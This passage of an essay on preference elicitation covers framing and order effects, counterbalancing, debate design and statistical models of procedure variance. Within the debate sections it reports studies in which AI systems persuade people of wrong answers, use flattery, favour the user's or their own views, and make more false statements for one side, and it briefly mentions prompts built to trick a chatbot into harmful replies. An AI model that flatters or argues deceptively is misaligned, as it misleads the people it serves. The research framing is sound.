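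The size of the shift depended on which wording came first. People who saw the negative wording first moved by about 10 points, and those who saw the positive wording first moved by about 17. This gap shrank with age and was no longer reliable at 60. Its direction can also depend on the topic. In earlier experiments, reported in *When Good Is Stickier Than Bad*, Sparks and Ledgerwood (2017) gave people a success rate and the matching failure rate for a memory-training programme. The negative description had the more lasting effect when the programme was meant to prevent memory loss, but the positive one did when it was meant to improve memory. The second pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the programme with a fruit extract that boosts energy. They traced the difference to whether the product seemed unfamiliar. Since even this small change of topic altered the result, a designer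 can't apply a standard correction from published studies to choices about savings.

Political scientists have found less persistence. The few studies in that field suggest that people mostly respond to the latest message unless the first one has been repeated many times (Boydstun, Ledgerwood and Sparks, 2017). Those studies used messages that emphasise different aspects of an issue. The arguments Ruth hears are more like those messages than like a success rate.

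### Carry-over between reflections

Carry-over is the influence of an earlier procedure on a later answer. The twenty fresh sessions imagined for Ruth would have none, but a real person would still have heard the arguments from earlier sessions. If she keeps her answer in a second reflection, she may have a firm preference or she may remember what she decided. A change of answer is more informative, provided that people change less often when the procedure stays the same. In the pooled studies of wording, the estimated effect is 13.5 points when comparing each person's two ratings, but 21 points when comparing different people's first ratings. A preference learner that relied on repeated reflections could underestimate procedure-sensitivity in the same way.

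One remedy is to disguise the second reflection by giving Ruth a matched problem with new prizes. This assumes that the new problem tests the same preference and that she does not connect it with the old one. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study casts doubt on the second assumption. Participants saw the disease problem and a similar problem about a nuclear accident, in either order, with opposite wording in the second. On the first problem, 79% of philosophers chose the risky programme when they read about deaths and 32% when they read about lives saved. On the second, both shares were closer to 50%, as they were for the other academics, so the first problem still affected answers despite the change of story. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before each answer and think about other ways of describing the case, but this did not reduce the effects of wording or order.

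Larger changes to a problem may do more to reduce the lingering effect of its earlier wording. In two experiments, *Sticky Frames and What's in a Name* found that switching to a different object reduced the tendency of negative wordings to persist more than positive ones, but renaming the same object did not. However, the more the assistant changes the problem, the less safely it can assume that the new version tests the same preference. For example, Ruth might insist on certainty when the prize is a million dollars but not when it is fifty dollars.

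The assistant could also wait between sessions. Anglim (2008), a psychology researcher who needed people to take a personality test twice, left at least a few days between the tests and tried to make them seem unconnected. This works only if people forget the first session before their preferences change. Ruth may forget the arguments within a week but remember her conclusion, and after a year her finances may be different. Further sessions also bring fatigue, practice effects, dropouts and guesses about what the researcher wants, according to the textbook chapter *Repeated Measures Design*.

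A designer can avoid carry-over by giving different people different procedures, once each. If the designer assigns people at random, the groups should otherwise differ only by chance. But this measures the average effect, and Ruth's assistant needs to know how much the procedure affects her. The assistant could give Ruth a single reflection and estimate from similar people how much her answer might have varied. That requires knowing who is similarly sensitive to procedures, and asking people may not reveal this. Philosophers who said they already had stable opinions about the dilemmas showed order effects at least as large as those of other philosophers, although these comparisons involved fewer people.

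A designer can combine several of these remedies and measure the carry-over that remains. Suppose procedure P begins with the argument for the principle and procedure Q begins with the argument against it. The designer randomly assigns people to one of four sequences, PP, PQ, QP or QQ, with a week between the two sessions. The first-session answers can be used to compare P and Q without carry-over. The PP and QQ groups show how often people change their answers when the procedure stays the same. The PQ and QQ groups both go through Q in the second session, so any difference between them beyond chance comes from what they heard the week before. Anglim recommends a similar but simpler check, which tests whether comparing each person's two answers gives the same result as comparing different people's first answers.

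The retirement survey in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) let 601 Cornell students revise their earlier answers where these conflicted. Carry-over does no harm at that stage, because people are meant to consider their answers together.

### Group averages and individual answers

When people go through several procedures, the designer also has to balance the order, since anyone may be tired by the fourth. For the half-set of procedures 1, 4, 6 and 7, four sequences are enough: 1-4-7-6, 4-6-1-7, 6-7-4-1 and 7-1-6-4. Each procedure appears once in every position and comes directly after each of the others once. This is a type of Latin square, and Richardson (2018) reviews the use of Latin squares in psychology and education. If a quarter of the participants follow each sequence, tiredness affects all four procedures about equally, and comparisons between the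 group averages are fair. Ruth, however, can follow only one sequence. If procedure 6 comes last for her, she may be tired when she answers it, and balancing the order across the group doesn't correct for that.

The order of arguments works the same way. A person's tendency to follow the principle can be written as m + e when the argument for it comes first and m − e when the argument against it comes first. If half the group gets each order, the e terms roughly cancel and the average is close to the average m, but every individual answer still contains either +e or −e. Both the size and the sign of e can differ between people. If half of a group sides with whichever argument comes first, as Ruth does, and the other half with whichever comes last, both orders will produce an even split between C and D. An experimenter comparing the two orders would find no effect, although every person's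 answer depended on the order.

Researchers can counterbalance order and still measure its effect. Pollatsek and Well (1995), in *On the use of counterbalanced designs in cognitive research*, complain that researchers often counterbalance their experiments but ignore the counterbalancing in the analysis, which makes real effects harder to detect. If order shifts people's answers and the analysis leaves order out, the shift counts as unexplained error. Recording the order lets researchers separate the shift from response noise. Under the proposal, a preference learner also needs this record because the shift itself is evidence that Ruth has not settled between two ways of valuing certainty.

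Averaging over both orders is sometimes the right choice. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured the preferences of language models, which researchers can question repeatedly in fresh sessions without carry-over. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever option was labeled A. The researchers averaged over both orders and treated the result as indifference. When they raised the sum to $10,000, the model chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both. Averaging also improved predictions of held-out choices across many models.

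In this example, a change in the sum was enough to override the label, which gives no reason to choose an option. The effect of an argument may survive a change in the prizes because an argument does give a reason. For Ruth, the effect survives when D's prize rises by $100.

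## What does it take to balance the arguments fairly?

Counterbalancing puts each argument in each position equally often, but it can't make up for a badly written argument. If Ruth's assistant makes a careful case for the sure-thing principle and a careless one against it, she may side with the principle whichever she hears first, and a preference learner would record a firm preference. The designer also has to decide which arguments Ruth hears, who writes them and whether each side can answer the other. Adversarially balanced presentation means giving each side the strongest case its advocates can make. Researchers have tested parts of this idea, mostly on questions of fact or politics.

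### Four ways to present the arguments

A designer could give everyone the same single argument, such as Savage's case for the principle. People would then be easy to compare because they all went through the same procedure. But the argument pushes in only one direction, and the designer may mistake the resulting changes of mind for corrected errors. The Osnabrück experiment, in which 59% of people followed the principle at the end, suggests how much the choice of argument could matter. Suppose that people change sides only when they read an argument for the other side. If everyone had read Savage's argument, the 32 people it persuaded would have joined the 87 who already followed the principle, making 119 (81%). If everyone had read Allais's argument, 33 of the 87 would have left, and only 54 (37%) would have followed the principle.

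The Osnabrück economists showed people the argument against their own position, which tests the arguments on both sides and reveals how easily each person changes their mind. However, each person's first answer then determines which argument they read. Someone who agrees with whatever they read would always end on the opposite side from where they started, so if their first answer was close to random, their final answer would be too.

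A lone opponent can also be very persuasive. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had 420 students answer questions about science, logic and probability. An AI then argued against the correct answer each student had been most confident about. The students were on average 95% confident in these answers, yet the AI persuaded 42% of those who discussed the question with it. A one-line hint that gave the wrong answer without argument persuaded 17%.

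Warning people doesn't prevent this. In an experiment on the 2024 US presidential election, participants knew that a chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). Science News reports in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that Harris voters who talked with a pro-Trump chatbot still moved almost four points towards him on a 100-point scale, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris. The effects weakened but persisted a month later, so a one-sided reflection could also affect Ruth's answers in later sessions.

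Showing both arguments together gives everyone the same material and lets them compare the two. But authors who write separately may not address each other's points. Savage's argument is that tickets 12 to 100 make no difference, and Allais's is that certainty is worth a lower expected payoff. Ruth would have to work out for herself whether either point answers the other.

In a debate, two advocates each make their best case and then reply. The advocate for certainty might say that drawing ticket 1 after turning down a sure million would be especially painful. The advocate for the principle could answer that ticket 1 is just as likely to come up in the second choice, where Ruth accepts the risk. The first advocate could reply that in the second choice she never had a sure million to lose. Ruth would then know that she has to decide whether giving up a certainty is a loss in itself. But a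 debate also gives the advocates' skill more influence, and the last speaker's point goes unanswered.

Ruth could argue one side herself, but this may not be balanced. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people who defended their own political views against an AI softened those views, and their opinions shifted more than those of people who argued against their own views. A user who defends her position against a fluent opponent is much like one who hears only the opposing argument.

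### Do opposed arguments cancel out?

In a 2022 doctoral thesis, one of the Osnabrück economists found that people switched choices about as often after reading both arguments as after reading only the argument against their own choice. This suggests that also showing people the argument for their choice does little to keep them from switching, perhaps because they have already thought of it. But similar rates don't show that the same people would have switched in both arrangements.

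In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) describe three experiments on a different principle, that people should respond the same way to equivalent descriptions. The argument for it was that the facts are the same whatever the wording. In the first two experiments, the argument against it was that a speaker's choice of words can convey information. For example, a doctor who mentions a treatment's failures may think poorly of the treatment.

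In the first experiment, a patient was considering a treatment that her doctor could describe as curing 80% of patients or as leaving 20% sick. Participants saw a pie chart of the results and read one of the arguments, both or neither. They then said whether it would be a mistake for the patient to let the doctor's wording influence her. Just over half thought that letting the wording influence her would be in her interest, and the arguments made no significant difference to participants' answers.

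In the second, participants rated how lean some ground beef was, once when the label said "85% lean" and once when it said "15% fat". The two ratings differed for 45% of them. When they saw the two descriptions side by side, 15% of all participants changed a rating, mostly to make the two match. Everyone then read both arguments, and only 2% changed a rating afterward. Participants also judged how reasonable it was to rate the beef differently under the two labels, on an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6. The average rose from 4.7 to 5.4, still on the unreasonable side. It rose from 3.3 to 4.4 among people who had given matching ratings, but only from 6.4 to 6.6 among those who had given different ratings.

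The third experiment showed each participant both wordings of a version of the disease problem. Participants chose the certain programme 71% of the time when the outcomes were described as lives saved and 55% of the time when they were described as deaths. About 20% of people changed their choice between the two. This time, the argument against the principle was that people can reasonably look at the same problem from several perspectives. Before reading the arguments, participants rated answering the two wordings differently at 0.4 on a scale from −3 (unreasonable) to 3 (reasonable), and the arguments barely changed this rating.

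If people read two opposed arguments and don't change their minds, either the arguments cancelled out or neither was persuasive. Only the first experiment can distinguish these explanations, because some of its participants read a single argument. Single arguments had no clear effect either, so cancellation is probably not the reason. The arguments may also have been hard to follow. In the third experiment, only 53% of participants correctly answered a fairly difficult question about the arguments, and the results cover only those participants. McKenzie and colleagues warn that the exact wording of the arguments may affect results like these.

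Political scientists have found larger effects of competition. *Political Preference Formation* (Druckman, 2004) found that wording can influence people less when they hear a competing description or discuss the problem with others. But *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (Chong and Druckman, 2007) found that competition changes the influence of framing without eliminating it, and that the quality of a message matters more than how often people hear it. So people who hear both sides may not end up with the views they would have held without hearing any arguments.

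### Does the better-supported side win?

Researchers need questions with known answers to find out whether better arguments prevail. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half had mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. In some sessions, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for opposite answers and cited sources. In others, a single copy argued for one answer, which was correct about half the time. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in the debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% when one copy argued alone.

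The published figures also show how often people with mainstream views changed their answers.

| Change of answer | Single advisor arguing against the person's answer | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up a correct answer | 61% | 13% |
| Gave up a wrong answer | 78% | 43% |

Adding an opponent made people less likely to abandon their answers, whether correct or wrong, but the effect was much larger for correct ones. In the Osnabrück study, by contrast, adding the second argument did not change how often people switched. The difference may be because the second AI brought evidence people had not seen and could answer its opponent, but no experiment has tested these two features separately. Among sceptics, the advantage of debate over a single advisor was smaller and could be due to chance.

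In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debates about unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single advisor. The percentages imply that 92 people judged debates, a sample small enough that guessing could have produced the final 57.6%. The debate group's initial score was unusually low, so some of its improvement may be regression to the mean.

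Arguing for the truth gives a single advocate a less dependable advantage. Jones and colleagues found that advisors arguing for true answers were more successful than those arguing for false ones only when people were already very confident. With one-line hints, they had no such advantage. To recognize the true answer, people may therefore need someone to explain it and an opponent to expose the weaknesses of the other case.

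These results support giving Ruth a debate when she is unsure about a fact. They provide less evidence about how she should weigh certainty against a larger prize, because there is no known correct answer for checking which side should have won.

### Three meanings of "balanced"

A designer who wants the arguments to be balanced might mean that the two sides should get equal space, have equal effect on people or have equal merit. Suppose Ruth thinks a lottery is due to pay out because it hasn't done so for weeks. Giving both sides equal space would mean spending as many words on her mistake as on the explanation that each draw is independent of the last. Giving them equal effect might mean leaving out the explanation, because it would persuade too many people. The designer couldn't give them equal merit, because Ruth's reasoning is wrong.

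Equal space is the easiest to check, and it matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, in conversations about British policy. The AI shifted people's views by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. In a second study, the researchers limited the AI to about 51 words per reply and made it respond at human speed. It then did no better than coached debaters. If a human wrote one side of Ruth's debate and an AI wrote the other without a word limit, the AI's side would have an advantage unrelated to its merit.

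Giving each argument the same number of words can be unfair, because some arguments take longer to explain. The appeal of a guaranteed million takes a sentence to explain, while the argument for the sure-thing principle needs a table and several steps. A fairer rule would give each argument the space it needs to be clear, up to a common limit.

A designer could revise drafts until each argument persuaded the same share of its opponents, so that neither side could win through better writing. However, there is no single effect to equalise, because an argument's effect depends on who reads it. In Osnabrück, Savage's argument persuaded 48% of the people who had begun with Allais's pattern and 59% of those who had begun with the reverse, although a gap of this size could be chance. Where one side has better evidence, equalising the effects also hides that evidence. In the COVID-19 experiment,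 a designer would have had to weaken the advisor who was right or help the one who was wrong. That help might well consist of false claims, since AI systems' most persuasive arguments tend to be their least accurate, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025).

Adversarially balanced presentation guarantees none of the three. It gives each side the same opportunity to make and defend its case, though one side may still persuade more people. For this to be fair, "strongest" has to mean best supported by reasons, not most effective by any means. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion, but flattering Ruth does not improve the case for either choice.

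### The charge of false balance

False balance means presenting a poorly supported view as a serious rival to a well-supported one, which can make people think the question is more open than it is. Critics could object that giving every side an advocate does the same. An AI system that arranged a debate about whether vaccines work might leave some users more doubtful, and a preference learner could then record a doubt that the system had created.

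One reply is that the opponent can expose a weak case. The debate experiments partly support this, but about 30% of the final judgements in the COVID-19 debates were still wrong. When the answer is known, the system could do better by stating it and explaining the evidence.

A better reply is to limit what the advocates may dispute. In the Allais problem, neither may dispute the algebra, the odds or the prizes. They can argue about whether a person should accept a rule that forbids this pair of choices. Experts who understand the algebra disagree about that, so giving each side an advocate reflects the debate accurately. If nearly all experts agreed, the system could still present the minority's best argument, provided it also told the user how few experts accept it.

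This reply gives considerable power to whoever decides which questions are settled. Some defenders of the sure-thing principle would call it a requirement of rationality and object to debating it. A designer who agreed with them could rule out Allais's argument in advance and would then find that reflection leads people to follow the principle.

### Who gets an advocate?

Even if the arguments for two positions are balanced fairly, a third position can be left out. In the Allais problem, a person can follow the sure-thing principle by choosing A and C or B and D, and can break it by choosing A and D or B and C. Allais defended A and D, but nobody in the Osnabrück experiment read an argument for the pattern that corresponds to B and C. The experiment therefore can't show how attractive that pattern would have been with an argument behind it.

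A case for B and C is easy to imagine. Someone who is almost sure of a million dollars can afford to gamble for more, while someone who will probably win nothing should take the best chance of winning something. This argument may fail once someone replies to it, but people can't judge it if they never hear it. A designer could find such arguments by asking pilot participants to explain each of the four pairs of choices, then looking for advocates of every pair that people still defend after reflection.

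The designer also chooses the reasons for each position. In two experiments, McKenzie and colleagues opposed the principle with an argument about what wording reveals, and in the third they opposed it with an argument about multiple perspectives. They made the change because it isn't well established that wording conveys useful information in the disease problem. That was sensible, but it means "the argument against the principle" was not the same procedure in all three experiments. If Ruth's record shows only that she "heard both sides", it leaves out which arguments she heard, and a preference learner needs that information.

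### When one AI writes both sides

An AI that writes both arguments can favour one side without being told to. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four language models for their views on moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, and kept 145 questions that the models answered consistently. The models then debated these questions with another AI model as judge. All four were more persuasive when they argued for the view they had already expressed. If Ruth's assistant treats the sure-thing principle as part of rational choice, its case for the principle might likewise be more persuasive than its case against it, though the study did not test human judges.

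The assistant may also favour the user's view. When Carro and colleagues told a model about the judge's outlook and let it choose which side to defend, it often gave up its own view for one the judge was likely to share. An assistant that knows Ruth chose A and D might argue less forcefully against that pair, so whoever writes the arguments should not see her answers.

The two sides' arguments can also differ in factual accuracy. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts* reports that, in the research on elections, chatbots made more false statements when supporting right-wing candidates than left-wing ones, despite identical instructions to stay factual. The researchers used an AI fact-checking tool to identify inaccurate claims, according to The Spokesman-Review. A designer could check Ruth's arguments the same way but would need to make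 sure the checker did not favour one side.

Using separate authors prevents one writer from making a half-hearted case for the other side, but two copies of the same model are likely to have the same leanings. The designer can also have each author argue both sides, then average over the two versions to remove any advantage from one author being more skilful. Averaging doesn't remove a preference that both authors share, so there is reason to include different models and people who hold each view. The authors should also write each round at the same time, without seeing the other's latest turn. When the AI debaters took turns instead, the judge clearly favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models.

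Each side's human advocates can then check whether the argument is the one they would make. Someone who has thought about the sure-thing principle for years and still rejects it is well placed to notice if an AI has replaced their reason with a weaker one. The same check is useful when humans write both sides. McKenzie and colleagues wrote the arguments for and against treating descriptions alike, and they believe people may reasonably respond to wording. In the ground beef experiment, the pair of arguments moved people slightly towards that view. This may be because the view has the better case, but that explanation would be more convincing if defenders of the opposite view had approved the argument for their side.

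Approval shows that an argument is faithful to a position, but readers may still not understand it, so the designer needs to test the arguments on people who will not take part in the main study. These people could explain each argument in their own words and say what they think it leaves out. If 80% understand the case for certainty and only 50% understand the case for the principle, the designer should rewrite the second one. The goal is for people to understand both arguments equally well, even if they find one more persuasive.

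Ratings of quality are a poor substitute for such a test. In the 2025 study by Carro and colleagues, AI debaters wrote arguments for and against their own views. Another AI model compared these arguments and rated those against the debaters' views as clearer and more relevant, although the debaters had been less persuasive on that side. Using AI models in place of human readers would also be risky. The 2026 debates improved human accuracy but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

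## How can disagreement among elicitations be turned into a measure of uncertainty?

A preference learner has to estimate how much of the disagreement among Ruth's answers is response noise before it can treat the disagreement as uncertainty. The arithmetic is old and fairly simple, but deciding which procedures to include is harder and can change the result.

### Separating procedure variance from response noise

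The simplest model of an answer has three parts: the person's underlying preference, a shift due to the procedure, and response noise. For a choice between two options, write 1 when Ruth picks the first option and 0 when she picks the second. Then

answer = m + d + e,

where m is her average tendency to pick the first option across all the procedures of interest, d is the amount by which the current procedure raises or lowers that tendency, and e is the gap between her actual answer and her tendency under that procedure. If m is 0.6 and the procedure adds 0.2, she picks the first option in 80% of sessions and the second in the other 20%. Reading m as her underlying preference assumes that she has one, which some researchers doubt.

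Procedure variance is the variance of d, and response noise is measured by the variance of e. To estimate both, the assistant needs several procedures and repeats within each. If it runs five procedures once each, any difference between the answers could come from the procedures or from noise. If it runs one procedure fifty times, it learns how noisy Ruth's answers are but not how another procedure would have changed them.

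Educational testers face the same problem, because a student's essay mark depends on the question, the examiner and the day as well as on how well the student writes. In the 1960s and early 1970s, the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed generalizability theory, which estimates how much each of these contributes to the variation in marks. It also requires testers to specify the range of questions, examiners and days that they want a mark to represent, because a mark that reliably predicts how the same examiner would mark another essay may be a poor guide to a different examiner's marks.

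With many participants, the theory splits the shift d into a part common to everyone and a part specific to each person. When order effects cancel out across a group, the common part is zero but the individual part is large.

The timing of the sessions matters too. If Ruth goes through one procedure ten times on a bad day and a second procedure ten times on a good day, the effect of her mood will look like an effect of the procedure. The assistant should therefore spread the sessions for each procedure over several days.

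### Four procedures with ten answers each

Suppose Ruth is choosing between savings plans A and B, and could reflect on the choice forty times without remembering the earlier sessions. The assistant combines two orders of arguments with two wordings to make four procedures, and runs each ten times.

| Procedure | First argument | Wording favours | Sessions in which Ruth picks plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
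| 1 | for plan A | plan A | 9 of 10 |
| 2 | for plan A | plan B | 8 of 10 |
| 3 | for plan B | plan A | 4 of 10 |
| 4 | for plan B | plan B | 3 of 10 |

She picks plan A in 24 of the 40 sessions, a share of 0.60. How sure should a learner be that she favours plan A overall, meaning that she would pick it more than half the time, averaged over all procedures like these?

A learner that treats every difference as noise pools the forty answers. The standard error, which measures how far an average typically falls from the true value, is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 40), or about 0.08. The observed share of 0.60 is about 1.3 standard errors above one half. If the learner initially treats all shares as equally likely, it should put the probability that Ruth favours plan A at about 0.90.

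A second learner treats the four procedures as a sample from a larger set, so it has four observations rather than forty: 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3. Their standard deviation is about 0.29, and dividing by √4 gives a standard error of about 0.15. Because four observations give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, the learner uses a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which gives more weight to extreme values than the normal distribution does. The probability that Ruth favours plan A falls to about 0.73.

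Now suppose Ruth gives ten times as many answers and the four shares stay the same.

| | 40 answers | 400 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled answers: standard error | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Pooled answers: probability that plan A is favoured | 0.90 | above 0.999 |
| Procedures as sample: standard error | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Procedures as sample: probability that plan A is favoured | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The first learner becomes almost certain, but the second learns nothing new about the average, because more answers reduce the response noise in each share but not the differences between procedures. With ten answers per procedure, the variance of the four shares is 0.087. Response noise accounts for about 0.019 of this, which leaves 0.067 as procedure variance. With a hundred answers per procedure, noise accounts for only 0.002, so the estimate of procedure variance rises to 0.085 and it becomes clearer that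 the procedures disagree.

The second learner would benefit more from additional procedures than from additional answers. Based on the estimates from the forty answers, doubling the answers to eighty would lower the expected standard error only from 0.15 to 0.14. Spreading the original forty over eight procedures would lower it to 0.12.

But even the second learner can become too confident if it stores only the average. Suppose the assistant runs forty procedures and finds ten with each of the four shares. The average is still 0.60, and the probability that it is above one half is now about 0.99, yet Ruth would usually choose plan B in half of the procedures. The standard error describes uncertainty about her average answer, but she may not have a settled answer for that average to represent. The learner therefore also needs to store the procedure variance or, better, the answers from each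 procedure. In this example, those answers show that order explains most of the disagreement. Ruth picks plan A in 17 of the 20 sessions that begin with the argument for it and in only 7 of the other 20, whereas the wording changes her share by only 0.1.

### How noisy are people's answers?

No real person could reflect on the same choice forty times without carry-over, but researchers can still estimate procedure variance across a group if each person answers twice. Suppose a person picks plan A with probability p under procedure P and probability q under procedure Q. Two answers under P differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two under Q differ with probability 2q(1 − q). An answer under P and an answer under Q differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the first two probabilities from the third leaves (p − q)².

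If researchers randomly assign people to the sequences PP, PQ, QP and QQ, the extra disagreement in the mixed sequences (PQ and QP) compared with the repeated ones (PP and QQ) estimates the average squared shift. If answers differ for 20% of people who repeat a procedure and 36% of people who switch, the average squared shift is 0.16, and its square root gives a typical shift of 0.4. Because the shifts are squared, those in opposite directions do not cancel out, as they would in a comparison of group averages.

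Evidence from repeated questions suggests that 20% is realistic for difficult choices. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two studies, six questions came up twice in every session, and the analysis covered 52 people. They gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three questions that nearly everyone agreed on, and 86–88% of the time on the three controversial ones. Only five people never changed their answer to any of the six.

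The published averages and the spread between people imply that two answers from one person to the same controversial question differed about a fifth of the time. So if Ruth answers differently under two procedures, that alone is weak evidence that the procedure affected her. The figures also slightly overstate stability, because a person's "usual" answer is whichever one they gave more often. Someone who answered by tossing a coin twenty times would appear about 59% stable on average.

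Some of this instability may have causes other than response noise. Boerstler and colleagues swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of their features to make the repeats less obvious, so the display may have influenced some answers. Some participants may also have changed their minds during the two weeks. Half of the answers to each controversial question took at most six or seven seconds, so choices that people make after hearing arguments may not be equally unstable. Those choices could be steadier, because people have thought them through, or less steady, because people have more reasons to weigh.

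The amount of noise also depends on the question. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to features such as years of life gained, then used those weights to score the patients. On controversial questions, people tended to be less consistent when the two patients' scores were closer. A designer therefore can't measure Ruth's noise on an easy question and use it for a hard one.

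A person might also apply a different rule on different days. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) distinguish response noise, which is greater when two options are nearly equal in value, from preference noise, in which the values themselves vary. They simulated both to test active learning, in which an algorithm picks the most informative next question. One such algorithm learned faster than random questioning despite response noise, but under preference noise it did so only when the variation was small. Procedure effects resemble preference noise, except that the designer knows which procedure was used to elicit each answer. A learner that treats these effects as response noise may therefore choose poor questions and overstate its confidence.

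Choices about who should receive a kidney also provide some evidence about whether people change their decision rules between sessions. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate statistical model on each session and compared the models' predictions. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed 80% of the time on average, compared with 89% for a simulated person who always followed the same rule. However, the simulated person made no random errors, so such errors by real people could also explain the gap.

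### Ranking only what every procedure supports

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a rule for judging a person's welfare when their choices conflict. Plan A ranks above plan B only if the person never chooses B when A is available, whatever the order, wording or other circumstances. The rule assumes only that choices deserve respect and that these circumstances do not themselves change what is best for the person. It makes no assumption about an underlying preference.

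For Ruth, the rule ranks neither plan above the other, since she chooses each under some procedure. This seems right for procedures that disagree as much as hers do, but the rule gives no degree of uncertainty. It would also leave the plans unranked if she had chosen plan A in 39 of the 40 sessions. A designer could avoid this by applying the rule to her more frequent answer under each procedure. Her answers would then be A, A, B, B, which still gives no ranking, but if she chose plan A in nine of ten sessions under every procedure, the rule would rank plan A higher.

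Bernheim and Rangel show that no other rule that always respects choice can rank more options. They also allow an analyst to exclude choices people make when they misunderstand the information they have. If the argument for plan B turned out to misstate the plan's fees, the analyst could drop procedures 3 and 4, and the version based on more frequent answers would rank plan A first. Without such exclusions, each new procedure can remove a ranking but never add one, so a designer who tries enough procedures may end up with almost no rankings.

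### Learning from people whose answers stay the same

Economists usually see each person choose only once, so they can't observe who would have answered differently if the choice had been presented differently. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to learn about the people whose answers would stay the same. In their example, 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. Suppose the default only pulls people towards itself. Then the 40% who opt in would share their data under either policy, and the 35% who opt out would refuse under either. These two groups make up 75% of customers, and about 53% of that 75% (40/75) prefer to share.

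The method assumes that people are randomly assigned a version, that the version does not change what they prefer, that it never pushes anyone in the opposite direction from the others, and that people who would choose the same option under either version prefer that option. In the paper's *Online Appendix* (2018), Goldin and Reck extend this to several features at once. If each feature always pushes everyone the same way, researchers can compare the procedure in which every feature favours one option with the procedure in which every feature favours the other.

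To apply this to the four procedures, suppose the forty answers came from forty people, ten randomly assigned to each procedure. Procedures 1 and 4 are the extremes. Three people in ten choose plan A under procedure 4, where everything favours plan B, and one in ten chooses plan B under procedure 1. So 40% of people would choose the same plan under both, and 75% of them (0.3/0.4) prefer plan A. With so few answers, the standard error of that 75% is about 20 percentage points.

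The proposal is most concerned with the other 60%, but a researcher can't infer their preferences from their choices without a further assumption. Without one, the share of all forty who prefer plan A could be anywhere from 30% to 90%. The researcher could assume that people whose answers change have the same preferences as similar people whose answers don't. But Goldin and Reck found that, in one company's pension plan, employees who were more sensitive to the default were also more likely to prefer enrolling.

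Order effects may break another assumption, that everyone moves the same way, because some people side with the first argument and others with the last. Without it, the range widens to between 20% and 100%. The method also affects which procedures a designer should run. A balanced half of eight procedures, such as procedures 1, 4, 6 and 7 in the Allais design, never contains both extremes.

### Learning a distribution of values

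AI researchers have approached the problem through "hidden context", which means anything that affects people's answers but that the learner does not observe. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that when there is hidden context, standard preference learning ranks options by how often, on average, people choose them over each alternative. This ignores how much better one option is than another. Suppose plan A is better than plan B by one unit of value in 60% of sessions, and plan B is better by three units in the other 40%. Plan A ranks higher because people choose it more often, even though plan B has the higher average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always recover the average values from comparisons alone.

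Their alternative, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of possible values for each option instead of a single number. In the simplest version, each option has a mean and a standard deviation, and the probability that a person chooses plan A over plan B is

Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The ranges need not narrow as data accumulate, because they represent hidden context as well as ordinary noise.

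To test the method, the researchers used a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful of two chatbot replies and others the more harmless one. The learner was not given the instruction each annotator had followed. When it was trained on both kinds of answer together, the features available to it explained 53% of the estimated variation in value, compared with 89% for the helpfulness answers alone and 77% for the harmlessness answers alone. The lower figure for the combined data indicated that the learner was missing relevant information. The researchers also tested prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply, using a version of the learner that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of values. The harmful reply scored higher for 32% of these prompts when replies were scored by their average value, and for 13% when they were scored by the low end of their range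 of values.

For Ruth, however, the method without procedure labels uses only the fact that she chose plan A in 24 of 40 sessions. It would estimate that plan A's mean is higher by about a quarter of the combined spread. Comparisons between these two plans cannot determine the size of that spread, so the learner would need comparisons with other plans. The method would also give the same estimate if she had chosen plan A six times out of ten under every procedure, which would show no procedure-sensitivity. A designer who keeps the procedure labels could train the learner with and without them to measure how much of the spread they explain, but the published experiments did not test this on one person's reflective choices.

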